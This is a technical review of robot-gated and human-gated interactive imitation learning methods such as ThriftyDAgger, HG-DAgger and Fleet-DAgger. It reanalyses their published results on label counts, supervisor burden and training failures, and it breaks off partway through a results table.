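Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object that a fixed rate does not fall as the robot improves. Their method, AIM, trains a network to predict where the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's, and its predictions fall as the robot comes to agree with the supervisor. They compared AIM with ThriftyDAgger on a simulated road with traffic cones and a roadblock. ThriftyDAgger requested help almost continuously along the straight road during the first 2,000 training steps. After 4,000 steps it still requested help near the cones, while AIM no longer requested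 any.

The requests did decrease under ThriftyDAgger, so the objection is too strong. One reason may be that the thresholds depend on all past states, including those the robot reached through early mistakes. A better policy reaches fewer such states, so the share of its new states that exceeds the thresholds falls below the requested share. AIM also sets its starting threshold at a quantile, the 95th percentile of its own signal, so its advantage on this road probably came from the signal rather than from abandoning a fixed quantile.

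### What doubt and risk each contribute

Hoque and colleagues also trained versions of ThriftyDAgger that omitted either doubt or risk. Each version ran for 10,000 steps on the ring task and on a task of stacking one block on another. The label counts below exclude the initial demonstrations, which supplied 2,687 labels for the ring task and 1,677 for block stacking.

| | Doubt only | Risk only | Both |
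|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: autonomous successes out of 100 | 49 | 49 | 73 |
| Ring: labels from interventions | 936 | 2,555 | 4,153 |
| Ring: interventions | 87 | 60 | 84 |
| Blocks: autonomous successes out of 100 | 31 | 8 | 52 |
| Blocks: labels from interventions | 841 | 1,922 | 4,196 |
| Blocks: interventions | 109 | 37 | 153 |

The full version did best on both tasks, by margins too large to attribute to chance in the 100 test trials. Hoque and colleagues conclude that both signals are critical. But the full version also had the most labels, more than four times as many as the version using doubt alone on the ring task and almost five times as many on block stacking. More labels usually produce a better policy, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of better-timed help from that of more help.

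On the ring task, the full version and the doubt-only version had almost the same number of interventions. They differed in labels because interventions lasted about 49 actions each with both signals and 11 with doubt alone. Hoque and colleagues say that the doubt-only version doesn't use risk to regulate switches, so presumably it also ended interventions without the risk test. Risk may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the supervisor in control for longer, rather than by detecting dangerous states that doubt had missed. A version that used risk only to end interventions would test this.

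But the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation. On the ring task, behaviour cloning with 4,004 labels from demonstrations completed 24 of 100 trials, while asking for help based on doubt alone led to 49 completed trials with 3,623 labels in total. Labels from moments of high doubt were evidently more useful than labels from further demonstrations.

Risk alone showed no such advantage on block stacking, where it completed 8 of 100 trials with 3,599 labels in total, compared with 5 of 100 for behaviour cloning with 3,532. Its interventions averaged about 52 actions, nearly as many as the 56 or so in a complete demonstration, so the supervisor was in effect demonstrating most of the task again. Risk alone did much better on the ring task, where its interventions were about half the length of a demonstration.

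Comparing the policies after equal numbers of labels could settle the question. At the rate it collected labels on the ring task, the version that uses only doubt would need about 44,000 steps to reach 4,153 labels, and its supervisor would have to handle almost 390 interventions. It might then match the full version or level off below it. Repeating the training several times would also help, since the published success rates seem to come from a single trained policy for each version.

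The full version also had a higher burden under the burden formula. On the ring task, it had three fewer interventions than doubt alone but required 3,217 more supervisor actions, so its burden would be lower only if the handovers in each intervention took longer than about 1,070 actions. The better policy may well be worth the supervisor's extra time, but adding risk did not reduce the supervisor's work in this comparison.

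Cai and colleagues came closer to comparing the methods at equal labels. They gave EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger 2,000 labels each, with a trained network as the supervisor. In simulated driving, policies trained with EnsembleDAgger succeeded 60% of the time, and those trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded 58% of the time. In a grid world where the robot must open a series of doors, the success rates were 38% and 42%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so they are no evidence that adding a risk criterion makes each label more useful.

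They do not isolate the effect of risk, however, because EnsembleDAgger used a fixed doubt threshold while ThriftyDAgger used quantiles. Cai and colleagues also set ThriftyDAgger's quantiles so that 5% of past states exceeded the doubt threshold and only 1% exceeded the risk threshold, so risk had little chance to affect the results. ThriftyDAgger also needed 9,500 steps of driving to collect the same number of labels that EnsembleDAgger collected in 3,600.

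### A success detector and unaided test runs

Unlike EnsembleDAgger, the risk estimate requires the system to recognise when the task is complete, because the function G supplies the only fixed value in the training target. A simulator can check the ring's position exactly, but on a real robot, a person or another learned system may have to judge success. If a failed insertion is wrongly counted as complete, its target is set to 1. This raises the estimated chance of success in the states leading up to it, so the robot becomes less likely to request help where it needs it.

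ThriftyDAgger also needs recordings of the robot working without help, because if a person always steps in before a failure, the recordings don't show what would have happened otherwise. For the ring task, Hoque and colleagues ran 10 unaided test episodes every 2,000 steps, or about 50 episodes and up to 8,750 robot actions over all of training. These actions are in addition to the 10,000 training steps, since the published action counts for the supervisor and robot already add up to 10,000.

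The training record of 76 successes in 86 episodes also excludes the failures in these test runs. Most of the earliest runs probably failed. ThriftyDAgger's first policy had 30 demonstrations, and behaviour cloning completed only 24 of 100 trials even with 45.

Hoque and colleagues repeated the procedure on a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, with five unaided episodes every 500 steps. These episodes could add up to 1,500 robot actions, as many as in the training. A failed attempt does little damage, but somebody has to put the cable back each time. For a car in traffic, unaided test runs by a half-trained policy would be unacceptable, and the risk estimate would have to come from simulation or from failures that occurred outside such tests.

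Early in training there may also be very few successes to learn from. On the cable task, the policy trained only on demonstrations completed none of its 15 test trials, so the supervisor's recordings may be the only ones at that stage that contain a completed task. Hoque and colleagues partly compensate by ensuring that 10% of the examples in each training batch contain a completed state.

### When the policy or the supervisor changes

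The risk estimate applies to a particular robot policy, so it becomes outdated whenever the policy improves, and the test runs have to continue throughout training. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by measuring progress on the task instead. A large network, already trained on many other robot tasks, estimates from video and a written instruction how much of the task is done. The system requests help when progress drops sharply or stalls. The same settings worked on four simulated and four real tasks without retraining the gate.

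They also tested ThriftyDAgger on the real tasks, with a person as the supervisor and a pretrained vision-language-action model as the robot policy. Its gate often requested help during attempts that were succeeding, particularly in early rounds. After two rounds of training, the autonomous success rate rose from 35% to 50% at moving bread from a toaster to a bowl but fell from 65% to 55% at stacking blocks. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the fall amounts to two trials and could easily be chance. After every takeover, the supervisor kept control until the end of the episode, so the experiment tested only ThriftyDAgger's rules for starting an intervention.

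Setting the rate of help requests per step makes unnecessary requests likely. If each step had an independent 1% chance of triggering a request, 63% of 100-step attempts would contain at least one, even if the robot would have completed every attempt alone. High values tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but a quantile threshold marks some past states as needing help no matter how capable the robot is.

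Reward-DAgger has the opposite weakness, because it detects repeated missed grasps only after progress has stalled for several seconds. Li and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. An accurate risk estimate could trigger a request for help before the failure happens.

A supervisor can also change how they want the task done. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) had a robot learn to wipe away a drawn line with a straight stroke, after which the supervisor switched to a zigzag. Disagreement among networks trained on straight strokes can stay low after the switch. Risk would probably stay low too if the success detector still accepted a straight wipe.

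Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the robot's proposed action and adjusts its width q whenever the supervisor provides a label:

new q = q + (step size) × (miss − m)

Miss is 1 if the supervisor's action lies outside the interval and 0 if it lies inside, and m is the share of misses the engineer will accept. With m = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.09 and a hit narrows it by 0.01, so the width is stable when one label in ten is a miss. The robot requests help when the interval is wide.

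ConformalDAgger's interval can widen during an episode, whereas ThriftyDAgger recalculates its thresholds only between episodes. After the supervisor changed strategy, ConformalDAgger requested more labels than EnsembleDAgger and learned the new motion faster. Its mathematical guarantee applies to the share of misses over a very long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work in short episodes. The interval also cannot respond to a change until the supervisor provides a label that reflects it. If the interval is narrow before then, the robot sends no request, and the label has to come from a person who steps in unasked.

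## ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger compared on data, burden and failures

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger on three tasks and concluded that ThriftyDAgger's requests for help produce interventions at least as informative as those a person would choose. The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded more often on two of the tasks, but it trained on more labels in all three, and the robot failed more often while learning. Whether ThriftyDAgger saves the supervisor time depends mostly on how one counts the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

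### Three tasks with a fixed number of steps

The ring and block-stacking tasks are simulated. In the ring task, the ring starts in a random position but the cylinder never moves. In block stacking, both blocks start in random positions. In cable routing, a physical da Vinci surgical robot lays the cable in a figure of eight around the pegs, guided only by small camera images.

| | Ring | Blocks | Cable |
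|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Initial demonstrations | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Labels from those demonstrations | 2,687 | 1,677 | 1,381 |

A person supervised throughout, using a keyboard for the simulated arm and the surgical robot's hand controls for the cable task. Every method started from the same demonstrations. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger were tested only on the two simulated tasks.

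The training steps include the supervisor's actions as well as the robot's, so a method with long interventions collects more labels from the same 10,000 steps than one with short interventions. The experiment did not correct for this difference.

### Success rates and label counts

The supervisor action totals in the paper's appendix include the demonstrations. For the ring task, the totals are 6,840 for ThriftyDAgger and 4,392 for HG-DAgger, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Without the 2,687 labels both methods started with, 4,153 and 1,705 remain, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The table shows only the labels from interventions, next to the number of trials each trained policy completed without help.

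| | Ring: successes out of 100 | Ring: labels | Blocks: successes out of 100 | Blocks: labels | Cable: successes out of 15 | Cable: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 1,540 | 3 | 2,710 | – | – |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 996 | 40 | 1,263 | – | – |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 1,705 | 56 | 2,858 | 10 | 301 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 4,153 | 52 | 4,196 | 12 | 347 |

ThriftyDAgger's lead of 16 successes on the ring task is the paper's best result against HG-DAgger, but it isn't evidence that ThriftyDAgger learns more per label. Behaviour cloning completed 24 trials on this task. From that rough starting point, HG-DAgger gained about 19 successes per thousand intervention labels and ThriftyDAgger about 12. This doesn't establish that HG-DAgger learns more per label either, because later labels usually add less than earlier ones, which biases the comparison against ThriftyDAgger. A fairer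 test would be to stop ThriftyDAgger after 1,705 intervention labels, about 4,100 steps into training at its average rate, and test the policy then.

Part of the difference in label counts comes from how long the person stayed in control. On the ring task, interventions lasted about 14 actions on average with HG-DAgger and about 49 with ThriftyDAgger. HG-DAgger also allows a supervisor to stay in control for 49 actions, and if this one had, the label counts might have been reversed.

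On block stacking, HG-DAgger did slightly better with 1,338 fewer labels. The difference in success is small enough to be chance, but if either method learned more per label on this task, it was probably HG-DAgger. The cable task is the most even comparison, since ThriftyDAgger had only 15% more labels, but it is also the smallest, with 15 trials per policy. With so few trials, two equally good policies would differ by two or more successes about half the time.

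The ring result is harder to dismiss as luck in the test trials, because equally good policies would differ by that much only about 3% of the time. But that figure applies only to the two policies that were tested. Networks retrained from different starting weights, on interventions from another day, could do noticeably better or worse, and the paper doesn't mention repeating any training runs. In the LazyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues averaged their simulated results over three random seeds, which is easier when the supervisor is a program, because it doesn't tire.

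The tables also contradict the paper's claim that every interactive method did substantially better than behaviour cloning on the ring task. SafeDAgger completed 24 trials with 4,227 labels in total, and behaviour cloning completed the same number with 4,004. On block stacking, SafeDAgger completed 3 trials and behaviour cloning completed 5. SafeDAgger's interventions averaged fewer than five actions on both tasks, and may have covered too little of the task to be useful. SafeDAgger used the threshold Zhang and Cho had recommended for their own experiments, whereas Hoque and colleagues tuned LazyDAgger's thresholds for these tasks.

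LazyDAgger reached 48 successes on the ring task with fewer than a thousand intervention labels. Judged on labels alone, it is arguably the best of the four, but it performed very poorly during training.

### Failures while the robot was learning

| Failed training attempts | Ring | Blocks | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 25 of 73 | 41 of 68 | – |
| LazyDAgger | 30 of 67 | 39 of 75 | – |
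| HG-DAgger | 0 of 83 | 1 of 125 | 0 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 10 of 86 | 9 of 120 | 2 of 21 |

The robot and its supervisor failed once in 228 attempts over the three tasks with HG-DAgger, and 21 times in 227 with ThriftyDAgger. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance on the ring task and fairly unlikely to be on block stacking, but two failures on the cable task are weak evidence. The counts exclude ThriftyDAgger's unaided test runs.

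An attempt counts as a failure here if it ran out of time, after 175 steps on the ring task or 100 on the cable task, whether or not anything broke. On the cable task, the software kept the robot at least a centimetre from the centre of each peg so that a bad action could not cause a collision. For many tasks, leaving some attempts unfinished is tolerable if it leads to a better policy.

The ring figures suggest that ThriftyDAgger often did request help in the attempts that failed. The supervisor took an average of 43.6 actions in each of the 76 successful attempts, which accounts for about 3,310 of the 4,153 actions. Most of the remaining 840 or so probably came from the ten failed attempts. If so, the person often took over in those attempts, but either too late to finish in time or only to hand control back to a robot that then got stuck again.

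The workload figures in the main part of the paper also omit those 840 actions, because the figures cover only successful attempts. Hoque and colleagues excluded failed attempts so that unsuccessful policies would not appear to take more actions simply because their attempts run to the time limit. That is reasonable for describing a typical success, but an action in a failed attempt is as much work for the supervisor as any other.

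After training, Hoque and colleagues tested the policies again with a supervisor available. On the ring task, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts, SafeDAgger in 17 and LazyDAgger in 11. HG-DAgger's supervisor intervened 23 times and took 342 actions, while ThriftyDAgger's intervened 27 times and took 426. On the cable task, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 15 attempts. Each method's supervisor intervened six times, taking 41 actions with HG-DAgger and 23 with ThriftyDAgger.

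The paper's abstract highlights ThriftyDAgger's 100% success rate with help, but HG-DAgger had the same rate. The comparison with other robot-gated methods is more interesting, because a person who isn't watching can only help if the system alerts them. ThriftyDAgger's gate worked well enough for all 20 attempts in this test to succeed, though that result is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

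### When ThriftyDAgger saves the supervisor time

ThriftyDAgger had fewer interventions than HG-DAgger on every task but required more supervisor actions. The burden formula adds handover time to acting time, so ThriftyDAgger takes less of the supervisor's time only if handovers are slow enough.

| | Ring | Blocks | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger: interventions | 124 | 201 | 31 |
| ThriftyDAgger: interventions | 84 | 153 | 27 |
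| Extra actions with ThriftyDAgger | 2,448 | 1,338 | 46 |
| Extra actions per intervention avoided | 61 | 28 | 12 |

The last row gives the break-even point. On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger needed 40 fewer interventions than HG-DAgger but 2,448 more actions, or about 61 extra actions for each intervention avoided. ThriftyDAgger would have the lower burden only if taking control and giving it back together took longer than about 61 steps.

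On the cable task, the system recorded the person's movements once a second, so the break-even point is about 12 seconds. Someone who has to leave a desk and work out what the robot is doing could easily need that long. The ring and block simulations waited for the supervisor to press a key, so their steps had no fixed length, but participants in a later study with the ring task took about two seconds per action. At that speed, the break-even points would be roughly two minutes for the ring and one minute for the blocks. Those are long times for a handover unless the supervisor is in another room.

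All this assumes that watching adds no burden and that both supervisors need equally long to take over. These assumptions don't fit together well, because someone who is already watching can take over almost at once, while someone who has been doing other work needs longer. If watching added no burden and HG-DAgger's supervisor could step in instantly, HG-DAgger would have the lower burden on all three tasks, however much burden a ThriftyDAgger handover added.

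Watching isn't free, of course, since the person can do little else meanwhile. Suppose that watching one step costs a fraction w of what it costs to act for one step. HG-DAgger's supervisor on the ring task acted for 1,705 steps and watched for 8,295. With instant handovers, ThriftyDAgger takes less supervisor time if

4,153 < 1,705 + 8,295 × w

which holds when w is greater than about 0.30. The corresponding values are 0.19 for the blocks and 0.04 for the cable. So even if watching is only a third as costly as steering the robot, ThriftyDAgger comes out ahead on every task.

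At the other extreme, suppose that watching demands as much attention as acting, so HG-DAgger takes up all 10,000 steps of the supervisor's time, and that its handovers take no extra time because the supervisor is already paying attention. ThriftyDAgger's supervisor is free whenever the robot works alone. On the ring task, that was 5,847 steps across 84 interventions, or about 70 steps per intervention. The average was 38 on block stacking and 43 on the cable task. If putting down other work, taking and returning control of the robot, and resuming the work takes longer than the average free time on a task, ThriftyDAgger saves the supervisor no time over HG-DAgger.

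With one robot, ThriftyDAgger is most useful when handovers are short compared with the time between requests. The burden formula implies almost the opposite. It leaves out the work of watching the robot, so ThriftyDAgger looks best when handovers are slow.

### Ten people supervising three robots

Deciding when to take over adds little work for a person who must watch one robot anyway, but it is much harder with several robots. Hoque and colleagues tested supervision of several robots with ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics. Each person supervised three simulated robots on the ring task, using all four methods in random order for 350 steps each.

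With the three robot-gated methods, participants played the card-matching memory game Concentration until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. They then had to switch screens at once, help every robot in the queue and return to the game. With HG-DAgger, participants had no game or chime and watched all three robots in a side panel, deciding which one to help and for how long.

| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
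|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the three robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Supervisor actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Time controlling a robot (seconds) | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Total time (seconds) | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |
| Pairs found in the game | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Steps each robot spent waiting | – | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

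ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure of the robots' task performance and the person's workload. With it, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with HG-DAgger or LazyDAgger, and participants found 58% more pairs in the game than with LazyDAgger, the next best method on that measure. The study had only ten participants, but the lead in completed tasks is about twice the typical variation between them, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

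HG-DAgger did much worse with three robots than with one, where the supervisor rescued every attempt at the same task. Participants spent about 57% of the steps controlling one of the robots, and during those steps they could hardly watch the other two. A robot that got stuck in the meantime would keep trying. LazyDAgger's robots completed just as many tasks as HG-DAgger's, even though their supervisors were playing a game.

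Most of the gap between HG-DAgger's total time of 533 seconds and ThriftyDAgger's 365 seems to come from the software rather than from how much help the robots needed. Participants took about 2.7 seconds per action with HG-DAgger and 2.0 with ThriftyDAgger. At ThriftyDAgger's pace, HG-DAgger's 198 actions would have taken about 403 seconds. Hoque and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's longer total time to the extra computing needed to draw three robots at once, which probably slowed the controls as well.

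However, HG-DAgger required the person's attention for the whole session, not just while they were controlling a robot. It therefore took 793 seconds of attention, compared with 365 for ThriftyDAgger. Even if HG-DAgger had run as fast as ThriftyDAgger, it would have occupied the person for about 626 seconds. ThriftyDAgger left participants about 260 seconds for the game.

After the last session, participants rated mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5 on questions from NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. They rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger similarly, and found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger clearly more demanding and frustrating. Participants found it tiresome to keep track of three robots. With SafeDAgger, they complained that they couldn't make progress in the game and that the robots kept requesting help in nearly the same situation.

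### What the study leaves open

Participants had no game to play under HG-DAgger, so we can't compare how much other work they could do, though it would obviously be very little. The lack of distraction probably helped HG-DAgger's robots. It also makes the workload ratings harder to interpret, because people were rating one job under HG-DAgger and two under the other methods. HG-DAgger still seemed more demanding than ThriftyDAgger, and this result is more convincing because HG-DAgger involved only one job.

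Unequal practice may have slightly favoured the robot-gated methods. Participants completed a full practice attempt with the robot-gated controls, but explored the human-gated ones for only a few minutes, until they felt confident. One of the researchers also ran the sessions, and people may give a method higher ratings if they sense that it is the researcher's own.

To speed up the study, Hoque and colleagues doubled the size of each robot action. This shortened the task and made it easier for the starting policy, so they added random noise to make it harder again. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.14, for actions that range from −1 to 1. Some of the robots' difficulties were therefore artificial. A gate can detect the situation that follows a random disturbance but can't predict the disturbance itself, and it isn't clear which method this favours.

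The paused simulation matters more. In the ring environment, time stops while the person is in control and hasn't pressed a key. Hoque and colleagues did this to avoid recording moments when the person was hesitating, and to let the arm come to rest between actions. As a result, the robot's position doesn't get worse while it waits for the supervisor to respond to a request for help. HG-DAgger's supervisor has to notice the trouble while the robot is still moving, so the pause helps a robot gate more than a human gate. A real arm holding a cable can wait for help, but a car in traffic can't, and research on people who monitor automated cars shows that they can need several seconds to respond even to an alert.

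Finally, the study counted tasks that the robots completed with help. Hoque and colleagues don't report how well any policy worked alone afterwards, so the results concern supervision, not what the robots learned from it. The evidence on learning comes from the three training experiments. The paper describes a human supervisor for each but doesn't mention any comparison between supervisors. HG-DAgger's results depend especially on the supervisor, who decides both when to step in and when to stop, so a more patient or more anxious one might have produced quite different data.

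### Comparisons by other groups

Cai and colleagues also included HG-DAgger in their independent tests, with five training runs for each method. Every method had a budget of 2,000 steps of the supervisor's time. For HG-DAgger, every training step counted toward the budget, because somebody has to monitor the whole run, while for ThriftyDAgger only the steps on which the supervisor acted counted.

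| | Driving: success rate | Driving: labels | Driving: total steps | Grid world: success rate | Grid world: labels | Grid world: total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 900 | 2,000 | 20% | 200 | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 9,500 | 42% | 2,000 | 7,400 |

In simulated driving, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger had practically the same success rate. ThriftyDAgger needed more than twice as many labels to reach that rate, and its policies earned a lower average reward (250 compared with 311). In the grid world, ThriftyDAgger succeeded twice as often as HG-DAgger.

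The grid-world result follows largely from the budget. HG-DAgger's supervisor intervened on only about 12% of the 2,000 steps and spent the rest watching, which yielded only some 200 labels. At that rate, collecting 2,000 labels would take roughly 17,000 supervised steps. This is a fair objection to HG-DAgger if the supervisor's attention is what costs money. If labels are the expense instead, HG-DAgger's 20% success from 200 labels compares well with behaviour cloning's 1% from 2,000.

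However, Cai and colleagues simulated the supervisor for human-gated training with a network that takes over when its action differs from the robot's by more than a set amount. The network never misses such a difference, whereas a bored person watching a screen might. Their budget also counts a watched step the same as an acted one and ignores handovers, which corresponds to w = 1 and instant handovers in the earlier calculation. They acknowledge that their experiments involved no people.

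*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) compared a robot gate with HG-DAgger, with a human taking part. The gate recognises unfamiliar states by how badly one network predicts the output of a second, random network. On a simulated racing car, it performed about as well as HG-DAgger with a similar number of demonstrations, and nobody had to watch continuously. This supports the general idea that a robot gate can choose moments for intervention as useful as those a person would choose. It isn't evidence for ThriftyDAgger's gate, which measures unfamiliarity differently and also considers risk.

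Other groups have tested ThriftyDAgger without HG-DAgger. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) reports how often the robot and its human supervisor succeeded together over three rounds of training. One of its simulated tasks is Nut Assembly, and the ring task is a simplified version of a task with the same name. ThriftyDAgger's combined success rate on Nut Assembly was 88.1% in the last round, close to the 88.4% that Hoque and colleagues found during training. On two real tasks, packing coffee pods and assembling gears, the rate rose each round but reached only 57.5% and 70%.

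These figures are much lower than the 20 out of 20 and 15 out of 15 in the original tests with help. The paper's proposed method reached 82.9% to 100% in the same round, but a person had monitored everything in its first round. Starting with a human gate may be a good way to prepare a robot gate, although the comparison can't separate the effect of that first round from the other differences between the methods.

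*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) counts how many supervisor actions a policy needs to match its supervisor, and ThriftyDAgger appears to need fewer than EnsembleDAgger. The task was to balance a simulated double pendulum, with five different amounts of initial data. ThriftyDAgger needed an average of 175 to 813 actions and EnsembleDAgger 512 to 1,161, though results varied widely between runs. But ThriftyDAgger kept requesting supervisor actions after the policy had matched the supervisor. In the most extreme case, the policy reached that level after 175 actions but had used 1,843 by the end of training. With the larger initial datasets, some ThriftyDAgger runs never reached it, while plain DAgger always did.

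*ASkDAgger* (2025) compares its method with a version of ThriftyDAgger that differs from the original in two ways. First, this version estimates uncertainty from five runs of a single network with dropout, much as DropoutDAgger did, instead of from an ensemble. Second, it calculates risk as one minus the highest value that the network assigns to any point in the image, instead of training a separate network on whether earlier attempts succeeded. A poor result for this version could come from either change.

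The best remedy for the uneven label counts is to give every method the same amount of human control. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this on a real robot arm that pushes a cube along a shelf. Its conditions include an operator who takes over at will and an ensemble of three networks that requests help when its members disagree. The budgets are short, at about 113 seconds of human control for one shelf and 128 for the other. They exclude the time the operator spends watching, so the experiment compares the methods better on data than on burden.

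Heo and colleagues also replayed the same 100 unaided attempts through several robot gates and checked where each gate would first have requested help. A request counted as well timed if the attempt failed and the request fell within a set period around the failure. The ensemble's first requests were well timed 63% of the time when it could select 30 attempts, and 60% of the time when it could select 50. Because 65 of the 100 attempts failed, choosing attempts at random would have picked a failing one about two times in three, though not necessarily at the right moment. This ensemble measured only uncertainty, and a gate that also estimated risk might have done better.

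## Fleet-DAgger: dividing a few supervisors among many robots

With one robot and one supervisor, a gate only has to decide whether the robot needs help. If ten robots request help while two people are on duty, the system also has to decide which robots to help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with fleets of up to 100 robots. Each robot works on its own copy of the task, but all share one policy, so a correction to one robot helps train the others.

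### Why human gating becomes expensive

With a human gate, someone has to watch every robot. If one person could watch three, a fleet of 100 would need 34 people, no matter how rarely the robots failed. Even three is probably too many, judging by complaints from people who supervised three robots with HG-DAgger in the ThriftyDAgger study.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet that began with human gating and then abandoned it, because it is hard to find enough people who can monitor and correct robots as a fleet grows. The first policy for each task came from demonstrations and HG-DAgger. In the second stage, the robots imitated one another's successful attempts, with extra weight on moments that resembled the run-up to a failure. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset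 the scene, so some of the human work grew with the number of robots.

An earlier system by Swamy and colleagues (2020) automated the monitoring of robots while still relying on human judgement. According to Hoque and colleagues, it learned one person's preferences while that person supervised four robots, then used those preferences to help the same person supervise twelve.

### The allocation problem

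Suppose there are N robots and M supervisors, with N much larger than M. At every time step, an allocation policy assigns supervisors to robots. Each supervisor can help only one robot at a time, and each robot can have only one supervisor.

If a robot can still act, a supervisor controls it remotely, and the system records the supervisor's actions as labels. If the robot has fallen over, dropped its object or otherwise reached a state it can't leave (a "constraint violation" in Hoque and colleagues' terms), the supervisor performs a hard reset, which returns the robot to the start of the task. A hard reset takes several steps and produces no labels.

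Fleet-DAgger ranks the robots with a priority function, which gives each one a score of zero or more based on its current state and the shared policy. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. It calculates every robot's score.
2. Supervisors who haven't finished a reset, or haven't yet controlled their robot for a set minimum time, stay where they are.
3. The remaining supervisors go to the robots with the highest scores.
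4. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if a supervisor is free.

The minimum time prevents supervisors from switching between robots every few steps. The score doesn't depend on how long a robot has waited, so a robot with a modest score could wait indefinitely if others keep scoring higher. The ranking also doesn't account for how long the help will take.

### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues measure an allocation policy by its return on human effort, or ROHE:

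ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The expected value is over runs. In the Fleet-DAgger experiments, the reward is 1 for each completed task, and human time is the number of steps, in hundreds, that supervisors spend controlling or resetting robots. Adding 1 to human time in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps.

Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 1,000 tasks, and the supervisors work 20,000 steps in total. ROHE is 0.1 × 1,000 / 201, or about 0.50. If 20 supervisors shared the same 20,000 steps and the robots still completed 1,000 tasks, ROHE would double to about 1.00. The formula in effect divides the reward per robot by the working time per supervisor, so it is a poor guide to how many supervisors to hire.

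ROHE also leaves out the time supervisors spend waiting for a request, and supervisors in the model can switch between robots instantly. A rule that splits their time into many short interventions can therefore score well, although LazyDAgger's burden formula would penalise it.

### Where doubt enters the ranking

The methods in the experiments differ in their priority functions.

| Rule | Who gets help first | Who comes next |
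|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Robots that need a reset | Nobody |
| Random | Robots with the highest random scores | – |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | Robots with doubt above a threshold, highest first | Robots that need a reset |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots with a high combined score for doubt and likely task failure | Robots that need a reset |
| C.U.R. | Robots that need a reset | High doubt, then high violation risk |

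Hoque and colleagues propose a new rule called C.U.R. (Constraint-Uncertainty-Risk). Its "risk" is the estimated probability of a constraint violation, whereas ThriftyDAgger's is the probability of not completing the task. A robot hand that holds a cube securely but never turns it to the target is high-risk under ThriftyDAgger's definition but low-risk under C.U.R.'s.

The two rules also combine their signals differently. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger puts doubt and the estimated chance of failure on a common scale and takes their weighted sum, so a very high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. C.U.R. ranks by category, so a robot whose doubt is barely over the threshold comes before one that is almost certain to fall but whose networks agree.

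At the start of training, C.U.R. gives a score of zero to robots that need a reset, because a robot with a poor policy would soon fail again. The supervisors spend this period providing labels and leave the failed robots where they are.

### Four robots and one supervisor

Suppose four walking robots share one supervisor, and the thresholds are 0.05 for doubt and 0.5 for violation risk, as in the paper's humanoid task.

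| Robot | Situation | Doubt | Violation risk | Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | C.U.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has fallen over | 0.03 | – | Second | First |
| B | In an unfamiliar posture | 0.12 | 0.2 | First | Second |
| C | In a familiar posture but losing balance | 0.01 | 0.9 | No request | Third |
| D | Walking normally | 0.02 | 0.1 | No request | No request |

Fleet-EnsembleDAgger sends the supervisor to B, where the supervisor's labels will probably improve the policy most. A stays on the ground, and C may soon fall too. C.U.R. sends the supervisor to A, which gets a stopped robot working again but yields no labels. If C falls during the reset, C.U.R. sends the supervisor there next, and B has to wait again.

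Neither rule sends the supervisor to C in time. C.U.R. detects the danger, but the only supervisor is busy. During C.U.R.'s initial period, A would score zero and both rules would choose B.

### One hundred simulated robots

In simulation, Hoque and colleagues used 100 robots and 10 supervisors. The supervisors were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The three tasks were walking with a two-legged humanoid, walking with a four-legged robot called ANYmal, and turning a cube with a four-fingered Allegro hand. Each run lasted 10,000 steps. Each period of remote control lasted at least five steps, and each reset took exactly five.

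During training, C.U.R.'s robots completed the most tasks and had the highest ROHE in all three environments. Their ROHE was up to 8.8 times that of another method. These results reflect how the fleet performed with help. Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with supervisors available only for resets. The table shows how many tasks the robots completed in those steps, averaged over three training runs.

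| | Humanoid | ANYmal | Allegro hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
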